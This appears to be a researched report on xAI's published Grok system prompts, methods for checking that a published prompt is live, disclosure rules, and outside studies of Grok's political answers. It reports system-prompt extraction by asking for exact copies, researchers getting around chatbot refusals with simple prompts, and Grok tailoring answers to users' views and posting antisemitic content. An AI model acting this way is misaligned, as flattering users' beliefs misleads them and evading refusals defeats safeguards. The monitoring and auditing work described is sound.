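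The argument also depends on exposure being a deterrent. If the prompt is public, a rogue employee or an owner can't slip in an instruction "without everyone knowing and judging them appropriately". The group also wants companies to publish their model specs, the documents that set out the values they train for. It suggests that governments consider requiring companies to publish both prompts and specs. A requirement in one large market would be enough, because a company that has disclosed its prompt in one country has disclosed it everywhere.

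A company could publish one prompt and run another. AI Futures Project argues that most companies are honest about most things, because regulators, investors and journalists punish an outright lie more severely than silence. It also proposes legal protection for whistleblowers, so that an employee who knew of a secret spec could report it.

This reply is reasonable about lying, but it doesn't cover what happened in July. The instructions that xAI blamed were missing from GitHub, but xAI hadn't necessarily lied, because by its own account it didn't know they were running. Penalties for lying don't stop a company from unknowingly publishing an incomplete set of prompts.

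Neumann and colleagues list several reasons companies keep system prompts secret: a hidden prompt may be harder to attack with planted instructions, it may contain methods a company wants to keep from competitors, and users who can read the safety rules may find ways around them. AI Futures Project accepts a version of the last concern, since a list of forbidden bomb-making techniques would itself be dangerous. It says companies could black out such passages and have outside experts confirm that nothing else is hidden.

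Secrecy also protects system prompts less than it seems to. Willison very probably got the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode by asking for an exact copy, and several approaches returned the same text. People got Grok's February instruction about Musk and Trump the same way, before xAI had published any prompts. Babuschkin then presented this as policy in a since-deleted post: "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". If determined users can usually get the text, publication mainly helps everyone else, and it gives journalists a version that the company can't dismiss as invented.

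Publishing system prompts works best as a deterrent against instructions that look bad on the page. The February line would have embarrassed xAI in any public file. The lines blamed for the July posts, about matching the tone of a post and sounding like a human, would probably have passed without comment. Publishing them would have let others test them afterward, but it probably would not have prevented anything.

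### What the files left out

The most obvious gap in the repository is the unauthorized prompt that led xAI to open it. xAI released the corrected prompt but never the unauthorized one, so the repository's history starts just after the change people wanted to see. Grok's own account is still the only source for the wording of May 14. To settle the matter, xAI could publish the faulty version beside the corrected one, as it did with the old instructions in July.

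It is normal for some text to be missing, because the published files are templates that a program fills in when a conversation starts. In the first prompt, the sentence about searching the web appears only if search is switched on, and the passage about memory appears only if memory is switched on. These two switches alone allow four different prompts. A template can also contain variables, which are named gaps for text such as the date or a user's preferences. The file shows where this text will go but not what it will be. Anyone reproducing a particular reply needs the completed text, with every switch set and every variable filled in as it was for that conversation.

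In July, the old instructions entered the bot's input at an even later stage, and none of the published files contained the lines xAI blamed. The files did contain other lines that seemed a plausible cause. Willison first suspected those, then added a correction two days later, when xAI named different text. Partial disclosure can mislead in this way because people look for the cause in the text they can read.

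Outsiders who read Grok 4's system prompt could tell that a simple instruction to consult Musk probably wasn't why the model searched for his opinions, but they couldn't tell from the prompt what the cause was.

The largest omission is training. The Decoder found in April 2025 that Grok had softened its answers about Musk and become more cautious on climate change and on Trump's approach to democracy, although xAI said the prompt was the same. If xAI was right, a prompt repository would not have shown the cause. AI Futures Project concedes that a patient company could train a bias into the model and so "circumvent any prompt transparency requirements". It demands public specs to address this, but a spec describes what the company intended, and the model may have learned something else.

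A system prompt sometimes hints at a model's training. In April 2026 Willison quoted OpenAI's instructions for its coding tool, which barred GPT-5.5 from mentioning goblins, gremlins or raccoons unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI probably added the rule because the model kept bringing them up. xAI's rule against relying on Musk's stated beliefs is a similar clue. Such rules suggest that the company has noticed a tendency, but they don't show where it came from.

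### What outsiders gained

The repository still gave outsiders information they hadn't had in February, most usefully a set of dates. Without the July 6 commit, nobody could have worked out that the published permission had been in force for more than a day before Grok praised Hitler, and the argument that the permission alone was not enough to cause this would have been much weaker.

Criticism was also faster and better informed. The Verge reported the new July wording the day after xAI published it, before the worst posts appeared. After those posts, NPR and Czopek could quote the instructions directly instead of relying on what Grok wrote about them. The press had carried out the promised public review of prompt changes, but this didn't stop the episode, and xAI kept the line until the scandal.

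Researchers can use the published prompts in experiments, for example by removing one line and running a model again. Some later accounts still contain errors despite the public record. Neumann and colleagues attribute the July posts to "unauthorized changes", which was xAI's explanation in May, and the Future of Life Institute places the February 2025 incident in 2024.

### How to prove that a published prompt is live

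The simplest way to check whether Grok is running on a prompt that xAI has published is to ask Grok for its instructions, with search off, and compare the two texts. A match is good evidence that the published text is in use, though the prompt may also contain text that Grok didn't repeat. With search on, Grok may find the GitHub file and recite that instead, so publication makes this check slightly harder.

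A statistical test avoids relying on Grok's account of itself. *Don't Change My View* adapts a method called Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues designed to establish whether a chatbot is using a known prompt. The test has four steps:

1. The tester writes a set of questions and collects several answers to each from the live product, then several more from the same model under the published prompt.
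2. A separate program turns every answer into a list of numbers, a vector, that represents its meaning.
3. The tester averages the vectors from each source and measures how closely the two averages point in the same direction, their cosine similarity.
4. The tester then shuffles the answers to each question between the two groups many times and recalculates the similarity each time. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, chance is a poor explanation and the prompts probably differ.

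The study tried this test on the real Grok 4 prompt in 50 comparisons. The prompt had changed in 37 and stayed the same in 13, and the test was right every time. Another experiment used subtle changes that made a model believe in a particular conspiracy theory and keep quiet about it. The test used questions about politics in general and caught all but one of the 186 changes across three models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

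These results are encouraging, but 37 detections out of 37 are still compatible with a miss rate of about 8 percent. The study compared answers under controlled conditions, whereas the @grok account replies to public threads using fresh search results. A different thread or different search results could change its answers even if the prompt stayed the same. The method also assumes that the model itself stays the same, so it would flag retraining as a prompt change. Running the test every day at the 5 percent threshold would produce about 18 false alarms a year.

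Missing a real difference between prompts is the more important error here. When the test finds no difference, its formal result is "insufficient evidence", which is much weaker than proof that the prompts match. The February instruction affected how Grok used sources on one narrow question. If no test question touched on that subject, such an instruction might not change the answers at all.

Proving that Grok was using the published prompt would require evidence from inside the system. xAI's servers could record the completed input for each reply, after the program has filled in the template and all other code has added its text. xAI could then publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the company-written part, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Outsiders could calculate the fingerprint of the published prompt and compare the two. In July, the appended instructions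 would have produced a mismatch within minutes, even if nobody at xAI had known they were there.

The fingerprint would have to come from a source that xAI couldn't easily fake, since a company could otherwise run one prompt and publish the fingerprint of another. An independent auditor with access to the servers could vouch for it, as could specialized hardware that certifies which program it is running. The automatic updates that Willison proposed are much cheaper and would have ended the delays, but the public would still have to trust xAI's deployment software, and the updates would miss any text that reached the model by another route.

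### What users want to know

Neumann and colleagues sorted the contents of officially released and leaked system prompts into topics so that they could base survey questions on real prompts. They then asked 109 people what they thought of system prompts. The participants overwhelmingly wanted to know about the prompts behind the systems they use. They cared most that a prompt protect their privacy and be free of bias. They also wanted some control, but how much and what kind depended on the aspect of the chatbot's behavior.

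With 109 people, a percentage could be off by about 9 points even if the sample were random. Agreeing that a company should be open also takes no effort, and few people would read a long technical file each time it changed. The study is more convincing on why it matters that people can't see the prompt. They may mistake an effect of the instructions for a trait of the model, and adjust their questions accordingly. Grok users and some experts made both this mistake and the reverse one during 2025.

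### Disclosure rules and official questions

On July 23, 2025, two weeks after the July posts, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. Suppliers can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, but they can disclose specifications, evaluations or other documents instead.

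The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued its guidance in December. The office tells agencies to obtain at least a usage policy, a summary document such as a model card, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. An agency may ask for more, but it can buy a chatbot without seeing the prompt. This applies to xAI, which sells Grok to the government. The disclosures go to the agency buying the chatbot, so they wouldn't help a member of the public check the bot on X.

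Under the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, developers report more than the system prompt. They also describe how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse. xAI signed the code's safety chapter, which contains this measure. Developers send the report to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may learn things that the public doesn't. But a prompt submitted when a model is released would not have revealed a later edit, such as the one made at 3:15 on a May morning, unless the developer had to report every change.

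xAI has been willing to publish Grok's prompts but has defended its datasets as trade secrets in its suit against California's training-data law, which it failed to block in March 2026. Even if xAI lost completely on appeal, the law would require it to release only a summary of the data, and no prompts. That summary would be too general to test whether a particular set of examples made Grok hostile or fond of Musk.

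Although xAI had been more open than most of its competitors about its prompts, it tied with the image company Midjourney for last place in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford ranking of companies' openness about their models. The index gave xAI 14 points out of 100, including zero for training data.

After Grok's antisemitic posts in July, a bipartisan group of House members wrote to Musk to protest and ask for an explanation. Poland's digital minister called on the European Commission to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which allows the Commission to demand internal documents. The Commission opened formal proceedings over Grok in January 2026, but the immediate reason was the sexualized images of real people that Grok had made for users. xAI may have told officials more in private, but its July 12 thread is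 still the most detailed explanation of the antisemitic posts that it has given the public.

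## Outside tests of Grok's political answers

After xAI published Grok's prompts, outsiders could change one part of the system, keep the rest fixed and count the answers. New York Times reporters varied the prompts for an article in September 2025. Researchers have since varied the user's apparent politics, the model version, its web access and the wording of the questions.

### The same questions under successive prompts

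Musk often corrected Grok in public. According to New England Public Media (2025), when Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilization was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk promised to fix the answer by morning, and Grok then named low fertility rates, a favorite concern of his. An example like this doesn't show what xAI changed overnight, or whether Grok would have answered differently anyway.

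The Times reporters used a fixed list of 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that they sent the questions to Grok through the API, each time with a different one of xAI's past system prompts. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports thousands of answers, so each question must have received roughly 50 or more, divided among the prompts.

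As long as the reporters used one model throughout, the weights, questions and scoring were the same in every run, and no thread on X influenced the answers. Any shift larger than the ordinary variation between answers must then come from the prompt.

With the prompt of July 11, Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes both results from the Times. The Decoder reports only that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics, which understates the second result, because those answers moved left while Musk was demanding the opposite.

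The counts alone are weak evidence of an overall move to the right. If 21 questions moved right and 14 moved left, for example, and each was equally likely to go either way, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. The grouping by subject and the changes after the antisemitic posts of July 8 are more informative. heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that xAI's first update moved the answers significantly to the left, but only for days. The answers therefore moved right, left and right again, roughly as xAI added, deleted and restored its permission for politically incorrect claims. The later prompt also told Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly, so the test doesn't show how much any single line contributed.

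One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Neither response matches the live bot's accurate answer in June, which blamed the right and annoyed Musk. The live bot may have found articles on the subject, received the question in different words, or answered differently by chance.

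The reporters also tested a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant comes from deliberate editorial choices. The slant depended on the prompt, at least for these questions, but the model may also have contributed. To find out whether Grok is unusually easy to slant with a prompt, someone would have to give xAI's July prompts to ChatGPT and Gemini too.

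### Search results and hidden instructions

The Times test could not reproduce all of the live bot's input. It left out the thread, the posts and pages that Grok retrieves while answering, and any instructions that xAI had not published, such as the old lines the company blamed for the July posts. A study from October 2026 suggests that retrieved text can affect answers a great deal.

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. It told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97 percent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok picked the Republican less often in heavily Democratic districts, doing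 so in 47 of 72.

Grok searched the web before answering. Its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 percent of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23 percent, alongside nonpartisan sites. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when the researchers took away its web access. This shows that most of the recommendations depended on searching.

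The conservative pages may not have caused the Republican recommendations. Without a search, Grok may have had too little information about the candidates to name one. Grok also generated its own search terms, and Parikh, quoted in Сизов's *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (2026), thinks a model's implicit values affect what it searches for. A tester could separate the effect of the pages from that of the model and its instructions by giving Grok the pages GPT had found, and vice versa. If the recommendations changed with the pages, the retrieved text would be the cause. If Grok still recommended Republicans when given GPT's pages, the cause would be the model or its instructions.

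Grok's sources also depend on what people ask. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited when voters asked about that year's Senate races. In that study, Grok used the New York Times heavily.

Convovo used the API, and OpenAI objected that this doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer apps refused to recommend a candidate, but Сизов reports that Parikh got around the refusals with simple prompts and that the resulting recommendations largely matched those from the API. The apps' extra safeguards apparently suppressed the recommendations without changing which candidate the models favored.

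Begeek also reports that the researchers noticed hidden instructions in some requests to Grok. If xAI was already adding such instructions to API requests in 2025, even the Times test without a prompt may have included some.

### Detecting a change from the answers alone

The Times method requires the text of each prompt, and xAI seems to have stopped updating its prompt repository around November 2025. *Don't Change My View* describes a statistical test that is mainly for monitoring, which doesn't require the text. A tester asks a chatbot the same questions at intervals and looks for a sudden shift in the answers. The method assumes that the model hasn't changed, so a shift points to a new prompt. The test can also check whether a published prompt is in use.

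In an invented example, a tester asks the same question about prayer in schools four times in June and four times in July. The tester turns each answer into a vector of two numbers, one for tradition and one for personal freedom. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers.

| Invented figures | June answers | July answers | Similarity of the averages | Regroupings with a similarity this low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
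| Case 1 | (1, 4), (1, 4), (2, 3), (2, 3) | (3, 2), (3, 2), (4, 1), (4, 1) | 0.72 | 2 of 70 |
| Case 2 | (1, 4), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) | (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1), (4, 1) | 0.83 | 10 of 70 |

In case 1, the June answers average (1.5, 3.5) and the July answers average (3.5, 1.5). The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction. The tester calculates it by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the results and dividing the sum by the vectors' lengths multiplied together, which gives 10.5 / 14.5, or 0.72.

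That number means little by itself, because two batches of answers from an unchanged chatbot would also differ somewhat. The tester therefore divides the eight answers into two groups of four in every possible way. If the month made no difference, the similarity for the real division should be typical of the rest. But of the 70 possible divisions, only the real one and its mirror image, with June and July exchanged, give a similarity as low as 0.72. Chance would produce such a result 2.9 percent of the time, which is below the usual limit of 5 percent, so the tester counts the difference as a change.

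Case 2 is the same except that one answer from each month is swapped. Ten of the possible divisions, or 14 percent, now give a similarity at least as low as the real one, so the evidence is insufficient under the test. With so few answers, one unusual reply can determine the result. The actual study used five questions for each experiment and drew random shuffles instead of listing every possible division.

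The test caught all 37 changes and passed all 13 unchanged prompts on Grok 4, but these trials all used the same two texts, xAI's own prompt and a version that the researchers had rewritten by hand to favor a conservative Christian worldview. They had added one instruction and altered four others, for example telling Grok to check media claims against "biblical values". One of the five test questions was about religion in schools and courts. The result shows that the test reliably detects this one heavy edit, but not how many other kinds of edit it would detect. The researchers could not try the faulty prompt of May 2025 because xAI had never published it.

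On other models, the test missed 9 of 231 changes when the researchers used short prompts that openly gave the model a religious outlook, more than it missed with the subtler conspiracy prompts. Some of the religious edits, such as one describing the model as "optimized" for users of a certain faith, may have had little effect on the answers.

An alarm does not show what changed, since retraining or a new search tool could also set it off. A tester could narrow down the cause by questioning the API and the app on the same days. A new model would be the more likely cause if the answers from both shifted together, while a shift only in the app's answers would suggest a change to its prompt or tools.

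An alarm also doesn't show that the change matters. *Don't Change My View* cites earlier work in which typing errors in a system prompt triggered the test. The similarity score would drop whether Grok moved left, moved right or only became more formal, so someone has to read and score the answers, as the Times did, to find out which happened. The researchers think existing political tests cost too much to run often, so the cheaper similarity test could run every week, with a political test only after an alarm.

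### The same question from different users

In the Times test, the person asking had no history or opinions. Timoneda made the user the component that varied, while the model, the script and the questions stayed the same. The 7,500 conversations took place through the companies' APIs or, for three systems, on local computers. The version of Grok was 4.3, which was also the model that answered people who tagged @grok on X around that time, according to Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*

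Each scripted user chatted for seven messages, revealing an opinion on the topic. The user then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a straight answer. There were 50 conversations for every combination of system, topic and political identity, plus 50 in which the user revealed nothing. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers and agreed on about 94 percent of the classifications. Both were also among the systems tested, but the main results held when Timoneda used either model's scores alone.

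Answers that set out both sides without choosing one counted as refusals, so the positions below come only from answers in which Grok took a side or endorsed a compromise.

| Grok 4.3, average position from 0 to 10 | User revealed nothing | User at one end | User at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion (10 = legal in all cases) | 5.00 | Strongly conservative: 0.07 | Strongly liberal: 4.05 |
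| Climate change (10 = scientific consensus) | 9.64 | Strongly skeptical: 6.78 | Strongly accepting: 8.35 |
| Nazism (10 = unambiguous condemnation) | 10.00 | Sympathetic: 10.00 | Neutral: 10.00 |

Grok refused to take a position on abortion 85 percent of the time. When it did take one, it agreed almost completely with strong conservatives but gave strong liberals a slightly restrictive answer. GPT-5.5 did nearly the reverse, averaging 8.40 with strong liberals and 4.82 with strong conservatives. Grok's figures rest on only 122 answers. The pattern could disappear if the answers Grok withheld would have run the other way, but it holds under a less extreme assumption about them.

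After the abortion questions, the user raised a new subject, asking whether people should have free access to guns. Grok answered only "Yes" in 16 of 46 answers to strongly anti-abortion users and in none of 119 answers to users who favored abortion rights. It had apparently inferred a general ideology from one opinion. The statistical evidence depends on which model scored the answers, because Claude Opus 4.8 gave bare "Yes" and "No" answers the same score, but counting one-word answers doesn't require a judge.

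Grok answered every user's question about climate change, but it changed its answer for skeptics. In most replies to them, it accepted that humans cause warming and played down how serious it is. It took the skeptics' side outright in 22 percent of its answers to one skeptical group and 31 percent to the other. The other five systems averaged at least 9.47 even with strong skeptics. Grok scored 8.35 with users who accepted the science, which is lower than its score with users who had revealed nothing, and agreement with the user can't explain that difference.

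A smaller test on vaccine safety, scored by GPT-5.5 alone, found that Grok departed further from the evidence. Grok averaged 6.98 out of 10 with users who had revealed nothing and 3.71 with moderate skeptics.

Grok 4.3 condemned Nazism to every kind of user, including a mildly sympathetic one, and pressing it made no difference. This is reassuring about how it behaves in private, polite conversations. None of the 50 conversations with the sympathetic user went wrong, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. More importantly, the test included no hostile thread and no instruction to match anyone's tone, the two conditions xAI blamed for the July 2025 posts. It was also run a year later, on a different model.

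### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda had run the abortion script on Grok 3 in February 2026, in 250 conversations that are not part of the 7,500. Comparing them with the matching conversations from July shows how responses to the same script differed between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 alone scored both sets, so the figures for Grok 4.3 differ slightly from those above.

| User | Grok 3: answers taking a position | Grok 3: average position | Grok 4.3: answers taking a position | Grok 4.3: average position |
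|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

When Grok 3 answered at all, it gave both liberals and conservatives answers that matched their views. Grok 4.3 stopped doing this for strong liberals, and it answered conservatives much more often. Timoneda concludes that Grok 4.3 leans significantly more conservative. That is fair overall, but both conservative groups got less restrictive answers from Grok 4.3 than from Grok 3, although Grok 3's figure for strong conservatives rests on only two answers. An ordinary bias score would not have shown most of these changes, since Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 average 5.10 and 4.72 if each refusal counts as a neutral 5.

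The comparison shows that Grok changed but not why, as Timoneda stresses. xAI may have intended the change, or it may be a side effect of other training decisions. The shift fits Musk's public statements, but an accidental shift in the same direction would fit them too. xAI also released Grok 4, 4.1 and 4.20 in between, so the change could have come with any of them or in several steps.

The Times result makes it harder to guess the cause of a shift from its direction. In 2025, xAI's prompts moved Grok's answers on social issues such as abortion to the left. But when tested without the public bot's prompt, the answers about abortion moved to the right on average between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. Instructions and model releases can evidently move answers on the same subject in opposite directions, and someone who watched only the live bot would see the combined effect.

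Grok 3 is no longer available to query. Timoneda could make the comparison only because the February conversations had been saved.

### The wording of the question

In August 2026, Chalkidis tested Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.4 mini on six disputed subjects, including immigration, climate change and the war in Ukraine. For each model, subject and intended user attitude, the test compared two ways of writing the questions. One set came from templates with a gap for the subject, for example "What is your take on the climate change and the appropriate policy response?" Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other set to imitate real questions from chat logs. Each set contained 2,700 questions, a third of them meant to be neutral.

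Three other models rated every answer from −2 to +2 between two opposing positions. On questions meant to be neutral, Grok's average distance from the middle was 0.36 with the templates and 0.05 with the imitations. The templates produced the larger lean in 15 of 18 combinations of subject and task. On requests for information about climate change, the two sets differed by 1.25 points. GPT 5.4 mini gave similar results.

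Chalkidis attributes the gap mainly to assumptions hidden in the templates. Asking about "the appropriate policy response" to climate change implies that the problem calls for one, and the model's answer accepts that premise. But some of the gap comes from differences in what the questions in the two sets ask, rather than how they are worded. One of the neutral imitations, for example, was "What was the Kyoto Protocol?", which gives a model little reason to take sides.

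This problem affects the other studies unequally. The Times asked the same questions with every prompt, so wording can't explain why the answers shifted, though it could affect how far they shifted. Wording matters more for the finding that Grok was fairly neutral without xAI's instructions, because other questions might have placed it elsewhere. Other questions might also have changed Timoneda's scores. The differences between users are more reliable than any single score for Grok's position on abortion, which depends on one way of asking.

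AI companies also test for political bias, mostly by changing the slant of the question. OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions, ranging from one political slant to another, and grades the answers. Anthropic uses pairs of prompts that ask for opposing positions, and scores competitors' models as well as its own. xAI's test of mirrored questions, on which Grok 4 did better than Grok 4 Fast, is similar. As Timoneda points out, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests each consist of a single exchange, so the model has no earlier conversation from which to infer the user's politics. A system could pass them and still treat liberals and conservatives as differently as Grok 4.3 did.

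### Access to old models, logs and live prompts

If Grok 3 were still available, an outsider could separate the effects of the prompt from those of the model by collecting answers from Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, each with and without the July 2025 prompt. Comparing the two models under the same prompt would show what had changed in the model. Comparing each model's answers with and without the prompt would show what the instructions added, and whether they affected one model more than the other.

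| What xAI could provide | What outsiders could then compare |
|---|---|
| Retired models under fixed version names | Old and new models with the same prompt |
| Every prompt in use, with the times of each change | One model with two prompts |
| Logs of the complete input, including threads and search results | The same reply with one post, page or instruction removed |
| Copies of a model from before and after post-training | Whether a tendency was already there after pre-training |

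The first of these mostly requires keeping old models running, which costs money but needs no new research. OpenAI gives its API models dated names, so Timoneda could record exactly which version of GPT-5.5 had answered, but a dated name only helps while the company still offers that version. The models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek in the same study were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so researchers who keep a copy can repeat the test at any time.

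Releasing logs could expose personal information in the input. This risk is smaller for the reply bot than for private chats because the bot's threads are already public. xAI could give approved researchers only the logs for a disputed reply.

Researchers can rescore the 250 saved conversations with Grok 3 by any method they choose, but all of them are about abortion. Without access to the model itself, nobody outside the company can now find out whether Grok 3 also gave weaker answers to climate skeptics, or what it would have written under the July prompts.
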